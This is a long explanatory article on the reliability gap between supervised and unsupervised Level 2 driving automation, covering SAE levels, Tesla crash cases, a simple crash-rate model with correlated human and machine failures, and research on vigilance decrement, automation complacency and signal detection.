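# Driver Assistance Without a Watching Driver: The Reliability Gap Between Supervised and Unsupervised Automation

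## What the driver adds to driver assistance, and what is lost without supervision

Many new cars can steer and keep their speed and distance for long stretches, as long as the driver watches the road and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are the best-known examples. The safety of such a car depends on how often the automation makes a dangerous error and how often the driver catches it, and the crash record shows only the two combined. If drivers catch nearly every error, a car with mediocre automation can have an excellent record. The reliability gap is the difference, or the ratio, between the automation's crash rate without supervision and its crash rate with a driver supervising.

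Walter Huang's trips past a highway fork in Mountain View, California, give an idea of what the driver contributes. At the fork, a paved wedge called the gore area separates the through lanes of US Highway 101 from a left-hand exit ramp, and a concrete barrier stands behind the wedge. Huang drove there in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020) describes data from earlier trips showing that Autopilot had steered toward the wedge and Huang had corrected it.

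On March 23, 2018, Autopilot steered that way again. On the earlier trips, Huang had corrected much the same error by turning the wheel. According to the car's log, as reported in GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, the movement began about 5.9 seconds and 560 feet before the barrier, and the system detected no hands on the wheel from then until impact. Investigators found no sign that Huang braked or swerved. The car hit at about 71 mph, and he died of his injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gave the probable cause in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) as Autopilot steering into the wedge because of its limitations and Huang not responding, likely because of a game on his phone and too much reliance on the system.

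### Who has to notice a failure, and who answers for it

SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, sorts driving automation into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). They run from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, automation that works wherever a person could drive. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, and the driver does everything else, including watching for stopped trucks, missing lane lines and the system's own mistakes. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within stated conditions. The person in the seat may look away but must take over when the system signals, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. At Level 4 nobody needs to stand by, because the system handles its own faults and brings the car to a safe stop.

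Responsibility for noticing problems shifts from the person to the machine between Level 2 and Level 3. The Level 2 definition does not require the car to warn anyone. The safety engineer Phil Koopman stresses in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the supervisor has to see the problem unprompted and prevent the crash.

A Level 2 driver who stops watching is still the driver, because SAE assigns roles according to the system's design. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* states the rule plainly: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." In October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and struck a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, which they have not confirmed. The California Highway Patrol responded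 that driver assistance does not relieve drivers of responsibility, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Holding the driver responsible may settle who is to blame, but it does not make a sleeping driver brake.

### The terms

A *critical failure* is an error or omission by the automation that would end in a crash if no human intervened. Autopilot's last move toward the barrier was one. The rate of critical failures per mile is λ. A *silent failure* is a critical failure without a warning from the system. The *miss probability*, m, is the chance that the human does not prevent the crash after a critical failure, whether from looking away, reacting late or steering the wrong way.

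Supervisors can also cause crashes, for example by intervening when the automation was driving safely. The *human-caused crash rate*, h, is the number of these crashes per mile. Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) describes a crash that would count toward h if the override caused it. *Effective reliability* is the average distance between crashes when the human and the automation work together in everyday use, including when drivers use their phones.

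A *takeover* is the human's resumption of control, whether or not the system asked for it. *Disengagement* is the broader term for any switch from automated to manual control, whoever or whatever started it, and whether or not a crash was near. A disengagement can happen without a takeover. In July 2026 the football coach Kyle Shanahan looked down for a dropped phone with Autopilot on, and his Tesla veered into oncoming traffic. DeMattia reports in *'It's Always Your Fault'* that Shanahan does not know whether the system malfunctioned or he accidentally turned it off. If he turned it off, neither he nor the system was driving for a few seconds.

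*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its actual failure rate warrants. Koopman gives the example of a hypothetical car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row; hardly anyone would be ready to brake at the thousandth. *Vigilance decrement* is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare signals the longer they keep watch, and it can affect even someone who thoroughly distrusts the system. A *driver monitoring system* consists of sensors and software that estimate whether the driver is attentive, for instance by measuring steering-wheel torque or tracking the eyes with a camera, along with the warnings and responses they trigger. The NTSB listed ineffective monitoring of this kind as a contributing cause of the Mountain View crash.

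### Four things that people confuse

Claims about how safe "self-driving" is can refer to any of four different arrangements, and each has its own route to a crash.

| Arrangement | What leads to a crash |
|---|---|
| A human driving alone | The driver's own errors |
| Supervised automation: a Level 2 system and a watching driver | Critical failures that the driver misses, plus crashes that the driver causes |
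| Automation alone: the same Level 2 system with nobody supervising | Every critical failure |
| A fully autonomous system (Level 4) | Failures that the system's own backups and safe stop do not contain |

"Automation alone" here includes emergency braking. SAE does not count it as driving automation because it acts only for a moment, but a car would still have it without a driver watching.

Most of the confusion comes from reading the second row as if it were the third or fourth. A driver supervising automation can crash less often than a driver alone, even if the automation would crash far more often than either without supervision. For example, Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, contrasts Musk's statement that the technology "enables safer mobility" for older people with Tesla's fine print, which requires the 93-year-old in a recent advertisement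 to watch the road. The drivers who most need the help may be the least able to supervise it. Safety figures from cars with capable, attentive supervisors are of little use for judging how safe the technology is for a driver who can't supervise it as well.

*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 92 percent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. Not even a Level 3 car was on the European market then.

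### Why an unwatched Level 2 car is not a robotaxi

Some owners now use Full Self-Driving for 95 percent of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Such frequent use does not show that the car could operate as a robotaxi if the driver looked away, because the designers of a Level 2 system may rely on the driver for much more than spotting hazards.

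Hardware faults show most clearly what the driver adds. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a standard published jointly by SAE and the International Organization for Standardization, gives several examples. In its Level 4 example, the main electrical supply fails, and the system uses a backup supply to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. In another example, a steering-assistance feature loses a camera, shows a malfunction message and switches itself off, so the driver must steer at once. This is acceptable when a driver is ready to take over, but if the driver is asleep, no one is steering the car. Mechanical faults raise the same issue. If a sticking brake caliper pulls the car to the left, a driver using a Level 2 system feels the pull and corrects it, whereas a Level 4 system has to detect the pull,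 compensate and stop the car.

The driver often also has to keep the system within its operating limits. Every such system works only in certain conditions, such as daylight on well-marked freeways. Level 4 systems enforce their limits, but a Level 2 car may let the driver switch the system on anywhere. Koopman notes that numerous severe crashes resulted from supervisors leaving a Level 2 feature on outside the conditions it was built for, and adds that a person often cannot judge where the limits are, such as how faded lane paint can get before a camera can't detect it.

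Some Level 2 cars brake to a halt when the driver gives no sign of supervising. This helps if the driver has passed out, but it helps much less if a critical failure occurs before the car has stopped. The car may also stop in its traffic lane, whereas a Level 4 car might pull onto the shoulder and call for help.

None of this follows from the label alone, because the manufacturer assigns the level according to its design intent and no test measures it. A company could fit a car with full backup systems and still call it Level 2; Koopman points out that an advanced Level 2 car might be indistinguishable in practice from a robotaxi. But the Level 2 label means the maker has not undertaken to make the car safe without a supervisor. When the driver stops supervising, the combined reliability of driver and car therefore drops to that of the automation alone, which can be well below that of a car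 designed to operate without a driver.

### The job that automation leaves over

Driver assistance therefore depends heavily on the supervisor. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people are badly suited to this role, writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

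Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, which suggested that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and an operator who has seen the equipment work properly for a long time will not be checking. It is also odd that the owners install the automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly.

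Taking over is no easier, because manual skill decays without use. An expert operator who has spent months monitoring may be a novice again, and takeover is usually needed when something has gone wrong and the process requires unusual skill. Operators also need a current picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge observed that those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up. A driver looking up from a phone has to do it in seconds, and Koopman estimates that a supervisor who has mentally tuned out needs tens of seconds. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge advised providing a reliable automatic response, or not building the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

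A road offers far more to look at than a quiet control panel, so the half-hour figure should not be taken as a limit for drivers. The automation errors that a Level 2 driver must catch may be just as rare, however, and experiments on complacency are more direct evidence about that task. Huang's earlier corrections are evidence that a person who is already paying attention can deal with a failure that takes only seconds to become a crash. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, makes the related argument that human variability is an indispensable asset and that few of the field's usual remedies would work without it. Bainbridge would probably have agreed, since her paper opens with the irony that more advanced automation can make the human contribution more crucial.

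In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) criticize the definition of Level 2 itself, under which the driver performs "the remainder" of the driving task. They study how people work with automation in aviation and military operations, and they see this as a textbook case of giving people whatever tasks the automation leaves over. The wording implies that these tasks form a complete and coherent job that a person can do. It also leaves the driver to decide when using the system is appropriate, though much of what the system depends on is hidden from view. They compare the driver to someone on a two-person team whose partner alone has the instructions. The partner may stop at any moment without notice, and the other person must then finish the work immediately and is at fault for any failure.

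After Huang's death, Tesla said the crash could only have happened because he was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga reply that decades of research made such inattention foreseeable, so a design that depends on drivers staying attentive is defective. Their opinion article reasons from aviation and laboratory work and gives no rate at which Level 2 drivers actually fail. In SAE's defense, its levels classify systems and impose no requirements, so a manufacturer remains free to give the supervisor much better support than the definition mentions. The criticism applies more strongly to regulators and companies that treat the definition as a safety case. Kim and colleagues report general agreement that the taxonomy deals poorly with collaboration between people and machines, but concede that a clearly better one is hard to write.

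## How supervision changes the crash rate

Three of the quantities defined above determine how much a supervisor contributes: the critical failure rate λ, the miss probability m and the human-caused crash rate h.

### The basic formula

When nobody supervises the automation, every critical failure ends in a crash, so the crash rate equals λ, the rate of critical failures. If critical failures happen once per 1,000 miles on average, so do crashes.

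With a supervisor, only a fraction m of those failures still end in a crash, which brings the rate down to λm. The supervisor's own mistakes add h. The crash rate of the pair, per mile, is

λm + h

and its effective reliability is 1/(λm + h) miles per crash. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use the same product of failure rates for test cars with safety drivers.

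When the human stops supervising, m becomes 1 because nobody prevents any of the crashes, and h becomes 0 because nobody intervenes. The crash rate is then λ × 1 + 0 = λ. Setting h to zero slightly understates the rate, since a sleeping driver can still lean on the wheel or press a pedal.

An estimate of λ must also include hardware faults like those described earlier. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, engineers rate a hazard partly by its "controllability", meaning how easily the people involved could keep it from causing harm. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) warns that these ratings may no longer hold when no human is driving. A fault that engineers rated minor because almost any driver could handle it can be critical in a car that nobody is watching.

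Supervision makes the car safer if λm + h is less than λ, or equivalently if

λ(1 − m) > h

The left side is the rate of crashes that the supervisor prevents, and the right side is the rate of crashes that the supervisor causes. With a critical failure every 1,000 miles and m at 0.01, the supervisor prevents nearly one crash per 1,000 miles, and it is hard to imagine a driver causing enough crashes to cancel that out. With very good automation, the supervisor can cause more crashes than they prevent. Suppose critical failures came only once per 10 million miles, and the supervisor caused one crash per million miles. The pair would then crash about ten times as often as the automation alone. Better automation gives the supervisor fewer crashes to prevent, but the supervisor can still cause one on any mile. The fatal override crash in Katy, Texas, mentioned earlier, may be an example. NTSB's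 *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that the driver had pressed the accelerator to 100 percent.

Medicine has better data on this trade-off. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive a closely related condition for a doctor working with a diagnostic AI system. If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, and the doctor keeps their shared answer whenever they agree, the pair is more accurate than the AI alone only if the doctor is right more often than wrong when overruling it. They checked seven clinical data sets, and the doctors did not meet this condition in four.

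A study of knee MRI scans shows how that can happen with fairly competent supervisors. The simulated AI was wrong in 306 decisions. The radiologists reached the right answer in 203 of those, leaving 103 errors, so m was about 0.34. But they also reached the wrong answer in 249 decisions where the AI was right, which brought the total to 352 errors, against 306 for the AI alone. In a study of spinal X-rays, by contrast, doctors corrected 55 of the AI's 64 errors and replaced only 25 of its correct answers with wrong ones, so errors fell from 64 to 34.

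These figures can't be used to estimate h on the road. The doctors had to commit to their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's answer, so they had a reason to overrule it whenever the two differed. A driver can go many miles without feeling any urge to intervene. But in both settings, a supervisor's catch rate alone is not enough to determine whether the supervisor helps.

### Why small lapses dominate

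A driver's chance of catching an error depends heavily on whether the driver is paying attention, so it makes sense to split m in two. Let a be the share of critical failures that meet an attentive driver. Let m1 be the miss probability for an attentive driver and m2 the miss probability for an inattentive one. Then

m = a·m1 + (1 − a)·m2

In a simple example, the system has one critical failure per 1,000 miles. An attentive driver misses 1 percent of these failures (m1 = 0.01), and an inattentive driver misses all of them (m2 = 1). The example excludes crashes that the supervisor causes (h = 0).

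| Share of critical failures that meet an inattentive driver | Miss probability, m | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.0199 | about 50,000 |
| 10% | 0.109 | about 9,200 |
| 50% | 0.505 | about 2,000 |
| 100% | 1 | 1,000 |

Going from full attention to 99 percent attention halves the distance between crashes. Suppose the automation has 1,000 critical failures in a million miles. A driver who is always attentive misses 10 of them, which causes 10 crashes. If the driver is inattentive during 1 percent of the failures, those 10 all end in crashes, and the driver also misses about 10 of the other 990, for a total of about 20 crashes. Lapses are rare, but a failure during a lapse is 100 times as likely to end in a crash.

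If the driver is inattentive 10 percent of the time, there are 109 crashes over the same million miles, 100 of them from lapses. Training the driver to be perfect when attentive would remove only the other nine. Halving either the inattention or m2 would bring the total down to about 60. An alarm could halve m2, for instance, by getting an inattentive driver to look up in time for half of the failures.

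This result depends on m2 being much larger than m1. If attentive drivers missed 20 percent of critical failures instead of 1 percent, 10 percent inattention would raise m only from 0.20 to 0.28, so lapses matter most when the supervisor is otherwise excellent. An m2 of 1 is also pessimistic, since a driver looking at a phone may glance up in time. With m2 at 0.2 and m1 back at 0.01, the car would go about 34,000 miles between crashes at 10 percent inattention, compared with 9,200 when m2 is 1. That is still only about a third of the distance with full attention.

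The same overall amount of inattention causes the same number of crashes whether it is spread across all drivers or concentrated in a few. If 100 drivers each cover the same distance, and 99 always watch the road while one never does, the group goes about 50,000 miles between crashes. That is the same as for 100 drivers who are each inattentive during 1 percent of the failures. The driver who never watches goes 1,000 miles between crashes. The group figure comes from averaging the drivers' crash rates and converting the result to a distance. Averaging their individual distances would wrongly give about 99,000 miles.

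The combined figure also isn't enough to determine how reliable the automation is. A pair that goes 50,000 miles between crashes could consist of automation that fails every 1,000 miles and a driver who misses 2 percent of the failures, or automation that fails every 25,000 miles and a driver who misses half. When the driver stops watching, the first car drops to 1,000 miles per crash and the second to 25,000. If h is negligible, the ratio of the crash rate without supervision to the rate with it is 1/m, so a large reliability gap means the supervisor is good but doesn't show how reliable the automation is. Distinguishing the two cars requires separate estimates of λ and m.

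### When the human and the machine fail together

Estimating m from how often drivers look away assumes that the human's failures and the machine's are independent, so that critical failures are no more or less common when the driver is looking away.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, multiplies failure rates in this way to argue about laboratory safety. If a researcher spots 80 percent of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70 percent, multiplying their miss rates (0.2 × 0.3) gives 6 percent of hazards that both miss. But with the same accuracy figures, the share could be anywhere from 0 percent, if the AI catches every hazard the researcher misses, to 20 percent, if it catches none of them. Radpour recognizes that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, and argues that an advisory AI's errors will be largely unrelated to human lapses of attention, but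 does not measure that correlation.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) works out the mathematics of dependence for readers of mammograms, X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. A computer program marks suspicious features, and the reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The analysis covers only patients who have cancer, so the program fails if it leaves the cancer unmarked, and the reader fails by not recalling the patient.

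They began with a model in which the reader and the program search separately, so that a cancer goes unnoticed only if both miss it. Even then, the chance of a joint miss is the product of the two miss rates plus a *covariance*, a number that is positive if the images that are hard for the program tend to be hard for the reader too, and negative if each is good at what the other finds hard. They judged this model too restrictive, because a reader who sees the program's marks may search differently, or may judge a feature differently depending on who found it. Their more general model makes no assumption about how the program influences the reader:

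P(reader fails) = P(reader fails | program succeeds) × P(program succeeds) + P(reader fails | program fails) × P(program fails)

The vertical bar means "given that". The last product corresponds to λm in the formula λm + h, and the one before it, in which the human fails even though the machine was right, corresponds to h.

Strigini and colleagues define an "importance index", t(x), for each type of case x. It is the probability that the reader fails when the program fails, minus the probability that the reader fails when the program succeeds. It is 0 if the reader does equally well either way, and 1 if the reader is right exactly when the program is. The reader's overall probability of failure for that type of case is the probability that the reader fails when the program succeeds, plus the program's failure probability times t(x).

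They illustrate this with two types of case. The numbers do not describe any particular product, though they consider the orders of magnitude realistic.

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in a trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cases in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Program fails | 7% | 41% |
| Reader fails when the program succeeds | 14% | 40% |
| Reader fails when the program fails | 18% | 90% |
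| Importance index, t(x) | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Reader fails overall | 14.3% | 60.5% |

Readers miss 23.5 percent of the cancers in the trial and 18.9 percent in the field, purely because the field has fewer difficult cases. Suppose the program's designers can make it fail one-tenth as often on either easy or difficult cases. Improving it on difficult cases lowers the field miss rate from 18.9 to 17.1 percent, even though these are only a tenth of the total. The same improvement on easy cases lowers the rate only to 18.7 percent, because readers do nearly as well on those cases when the program fails as when it works.

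In the field, the program fails on 10.4 percent of cases, and the importance index, t(x), averages 0.086. The program's failures add 2.3 percentage points to the readers' miss rate, but multiplying the two averages gives only 0.9. The other 1.4 points are the covariance between the program's failure rate and t(x), which is positive here because the program fails most often on the cases where readers depend on it most.

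A high t(x) does not prove that the program's failure misled anyone. Strigini and colleagues point out that a class of "difficult" cases may contain easier images that both the reader and the program get right, and harder ones that both get wrong. In that case, t(x) would be high even if the reader ignored the program. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires finer classes and more data, and may not be feasible.

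### From mammograms to roads

The mammogram program only advises, so a reader who ignores it relies on their own judgment. In a Level 2 car, the automation is already steering, and its actions take effect unless the driver intervenes. So while readers in the example miss 14 percent of easy cancers even when the program has marked them, a driver who does nothing while the automation drives correctly causes no crash. But a completely passive driver misses every critical failure, so m is 1.

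The covariance carries over, though. Both λ and m vary from one stretch of road to another. If m on a given stretch is the chance that the driver would miss a critical failure there, the overall crash rate is

average λ × average m + covariance of λ and m + average h

with the averages taken over miles driven. The simpler λm + h is still correct as long as m is the miss probability *given a critical failure*, which is how the terms above define it. It goes wrong when someone fills in m from the share of miles on which drivers look away.

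That mistake can be large. Suppose that 10 percent of miles are hard for the automation and account for half of its critical failures. It fails once per 200 miles on the hard miles and once per 1,800 on the easy ones, or once per 1,000 miles overall, as before. The driver is inattentive on 10 percent of all miles, again with m1 = 0.01 and m2 = 1. The rows below differ only in where the inattentive miles occur.

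| Where the inattentive miles fall | Share of critical failures that meet an inattentive driver | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all roads | 10% | about 9,200 |
| Only on easy stretches | 5.6% | about 15,400 |
| Only on hard stretches | 50% | about 2,000 |

Drivers who look away mainly when the road is easy can be considerably safer than the total time they spend looking away would suggest, but only if the stretches that seem easy to them are also easy for the automation. Koopman expects drivers to learn where a feature performs poorly, such as at exit ramp splits, and to be ready there, while relaxing about whatever has always worked. This learning lowers the covariance for familiar weaknesses but leaves drivers poorly prepared for a failure where the system has been reliable. Knowing about a weakness does not always keep a driver safe, as Walter Huang's crash showed.

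Low sun can blind a camera and a driver at the same moment, which makes supervision less useful. A driver who cannot see the stopped car ahead is not much better at preventing a crash than one who is looking at a phone. The camera and driver may not both fail, though, because the driver can lower the visor or slow down, and the camera can adjust its exposure.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating such crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine incidents, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's camera-based Full Self-Driving was on in reduced visibility such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that its view was impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected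 three of the nine.

NHTSA does not report how well the drivers could see, so these crashes do not establish that a single cause blinded both driver and camera. They do point to another source of dependence. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired the system. A driver who can see clearly and does not know the camera's view is impaired has no particular reason to be on guard. λ then rises, and m does not fall to compensate.

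The crash rate can also change when people drive in different places, even if the car and the driver stay the same. In the example above, if hard stretches grew from 10 to 20 percent of miles, the same automation would have a critical failure about every 690 miles instead of every 1,000. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, makes this objection to methods that assess self-driving cars by a single probability of an accident per mile. In one of his examples, a fleet has no accidents, yet the estimate of its overall accident rate gets worse because conditions that had been rare and little tested became more common. He adds that the mix for an individual car can differ considerably from the fleet average. For example, an owner who commutes into the rising sun may have a different crash rate from the average owner.

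### What the formula leaves out

The rate λm + h counts a dented bumper and a fatal collision as one crash each. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, separate minor accidents from serious ones in a model of a car with no supervisor. In the model, serious accidents can happen only above 15 meters per second (about 34 mph), and accidents at lower speeds count as minor. A given chance of overlooking a hazard does more harm on the open road than at intersections when the car is moving fast, and less when it is moving slowly. Severity also matters when assessing a supervisor. Someone who catches most of the automation's errors in parking lots but few on freeways might prevent a large share of the crashes and hardly any of the deaths.

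The formula also leaves out time. In Popov and colleagues' model, a hazard lasts for some time, the car may notice it late, and some hazards resolve on their own, as when a braking car ahead speeds up again. Popov reports that in an earlier version of the model, the length of the delay made no visible difference to safety. But those delays lasted only about one to three seconds, and a human who has to look up, understand the scene and then act can easily need longer. A driver with eight seconds to respond may catch nearly every failure that the same driver would miss with two seconds. A single m combines these cases, so it can fall because the system gives earlier warnings, even if drivers are no more attentive.

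Finally, the formula treats λ, m and h as fixed, although people adapt to the machine they work with. Strigini and colleagues expect mammogram readers to change as they get to know the program, by relying on it too much or getting better at spotting its failures. They think readers might not notice a modest improvement in the program, because fewer than 1 percent of screened patients have cancer and the program seldom misses one. Drivers get much more feedback, since they can watch the automation handle one traffic light after another. Koopman and Osyk argue that supervisors find it harder to keep a car safe as its automation matures. If so, combining the failure rate of newer software with the miss probability of drivers supervising an older version will overstate how safe the driver and software are together.

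## Why people stop watching automation that rarely fails

In the worked examples above, inattention was simply a percentage. Psychologists have four main explanations for it. Watching for rare events is hard work, and people get worse at it as they go on. People also turn to other things once they trust a machine. Someone who is alert and looking can still overlook a signal because it almost never appears. And sometimes checking less often is a sensible use of attention. All four can affect the same driver on one trip, but they have different remedies. A rest break may revive a tired driver, but it won't persuade a driver who has concluded that the car doesn't need watching to start watching it again.

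### Watching is tiring

In the 1940s, the British air force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial one small step per second and press a key whenever it made a double step. During a two-hour watch, they missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour, about 26 percent in the second half hour, and only slightly more after that. The online overview *Vigilance and Sustained Attention* credits this clock test, published in 1948, with the first experimental demonstration of this decline, known as the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from the same line of research.

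Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton looked for the same decline in drivers in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). Participants watched for road hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. They detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and their reactions slowed too. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful.

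The researchers then ran a second experiment to find out why drivers get worse at monitoring. Giving drivers more to check should help if monitoring bores them until they disengage, but hurt if it exhausts them. Sixty licensed drivers, mostly students, sat in a simulator that steered itself at 60 mph along a straight rural road in fog. Cars were waiting at the intersections, and about 5 percent of them stuck out 1.25 feet into the driver's lane. The simulated automation could not detect these, so drivers had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. Each waiting car was visible for about a third of a second. Some drivers passed a waiting car every two seconds and others every four. The cars alternated between the left and right sides of the road for some drivers and appeared on a random side for others.

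Drivers caught fewer of the dangerous cars when cars came faster or on an unpredictable side, which supports exhaustion over boredom. Most of the decline in detection over time came after the first ten minutes. If exhaustion is the cause, detection should decline more steeply when the task is harder. It fell by 20 percent in the hardest condition and 6 percent in the easiest, but that difference was not statistically significant. Drivers with the harder task did not rate it as harder, so they may not notice when supervising has become more than they can manage.

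Some researchers still think drivers stop paying attention because they are bored. *Mind the road* (2025), a study that recorded the brain activity of 28 people in a driving simulator, starts from the premise that partial automation lowers vigilance because drivers have less to do. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes two recent experiments in which people tracked a target in a driving-like task while responding to some signals and ignoring others. Their performance began to decline within sessions of about 12 minutes, and the timing depended on how fast the signals came. The results gave some support to exhaustion and boredom as explanations, and also to the idea that attention drifts because something else comes to seem more worthwhile. All three explanations may be right, for different people or different stretches of road.

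It is less clear how much of this applies to a real car. Even in the slower condition of the 60-driver experiment, a dangerous car appeared every 75 seconds on average, or every 1.25 miles, while the automation in the worked examples above fails once per 1,000 miles. Spotting a slightly protruding bumper through fog in a third of a second is also closer to an eye test than to most of what a Level 2 driver has to notice. Cabrall et al. (2016) compared the classic vigilance experiments with published studies of drivers and found little overlap between the tasks.

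The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further and argues that the decrement arises largely because laboratories make people stare at dull displays. Against this, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a recent review, cites studies of automated driving, which have consistently found that drivers get worse at detecting critical events. Simulator drives are also laboratory tasks, so they only partly answer Hancock's argument.

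Manual drivers tire too, so the decline in vigilance matters for the reliability gap mainly if supervising automation makes it worse. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024) suggests that it does.

### Trusting a machine that has worked so far

Automation complacency depends on what the watcher has seen the machine do, unlike the vigilance decrement. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman's group ran the best-known experiments on it while studying airline cockpits.

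In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation on a computer. The participants kept a moving target centered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while the automation monitored four gauges. In every ten-minute block, a gauge drifted out of its normal range 16 times. The automation usually detected and corrected the problem. When it did not, the failure was silent. A green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the bad gauge and press a key. The researchers told participants in advance that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

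For half the participants, the automation's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 problems in every block for some of them, and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other half, reliability alternated between those two levels from one block to the next. Both halves therefore faced an average of 4.5 failures per block.

The people with changeable automation were soon catching more than 80 percent of its failures. Those with constant automation did significantly worse from the second block on, and their detection rate stayed low for the rest of the experiment. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

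Whether the constant automation was good or bad made no significant difference. People who had seen it miss 7 problems in every block were about as poor at catching its misses as people who had seen it miss 2. Parasuraman and colleagues explain this by saying that people form an opinion of a machine early on and stop revising it if the machine keeps behaving the same way. People keep revising their opinion of a machine that is noticeably better on some days than others. A car that drives the same commute the same way every morning is much closer to the constant condition.

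*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people in all. The gap between constant and changeable automation appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, the gap disappeared, and they caught the failures very efficiently with either kind of automation. So, at least in this simulation, people became complacent only when they had other tasks to do. In a 2010 review of the research, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey also concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention. They added that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it.

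A Level 2 driver officially has no competing task, since the car has taken over the steering and the pedals. If competing tasks make people miss failures, the phone matters a great deal because it provides one. But the drivers in the fog had nothing else to do either, and they still got worse. The results may differ because the signals lasted for different lengths of time. A bad gauge stayed bad for ten seconds, so someone whose mind had wandered could still catch it, while a driver in the fog could miss the signal by blinking at the wrong moment. Real critical failures can be brief or lasting.

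These experiments used automation far less reliable than anything a carmaker would sell. Even the better version missed one problem in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would still be harmful at reliabilities between 99 and 100 percent, but they did not test that.

### Missing what hardly ever appears

Airport screeners look for weapons in bags that almost never contain one. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues imitated this job by having people search cluttered images for a target object. The searchers missed about 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. The images were no harder to search when targets were rare, but the searchers had become used to finding nothing.

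*Signal detection theory* distinguishes two possible causes of a rise in misses. In this theory, everything a person inspects produces some amount of evidence that it is a real signal, and the person responds if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Real signals tend to produce more evidence than harmless events, but the amounts overlap. If the overlap grows, people miss more signals because their *sensitivity*, or ability to tell signals from harmless events, has fallen. They also miss more if they raise the threshold.

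The share of signals caught (the hit rate) looks the same in both cases, so researchers also count false alarms, which are responses to harmless events. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 16 percent becomes −1. Suppose a driver begins a trip with the rates in the top row below. The other two rows show two ways in which the driver's hit rate could fall to 69 percent.

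| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Later, with a stricter threshold | 69% | 7% | 2 |
| Later, with poorer sensitivity | 69% | 31% | 1 |

A driver with a stricter threshold responds less readily to both dangerous and safe situations but can still tell them apart as well as before, whereas a driver with poorer sensitivity confuses them more often.

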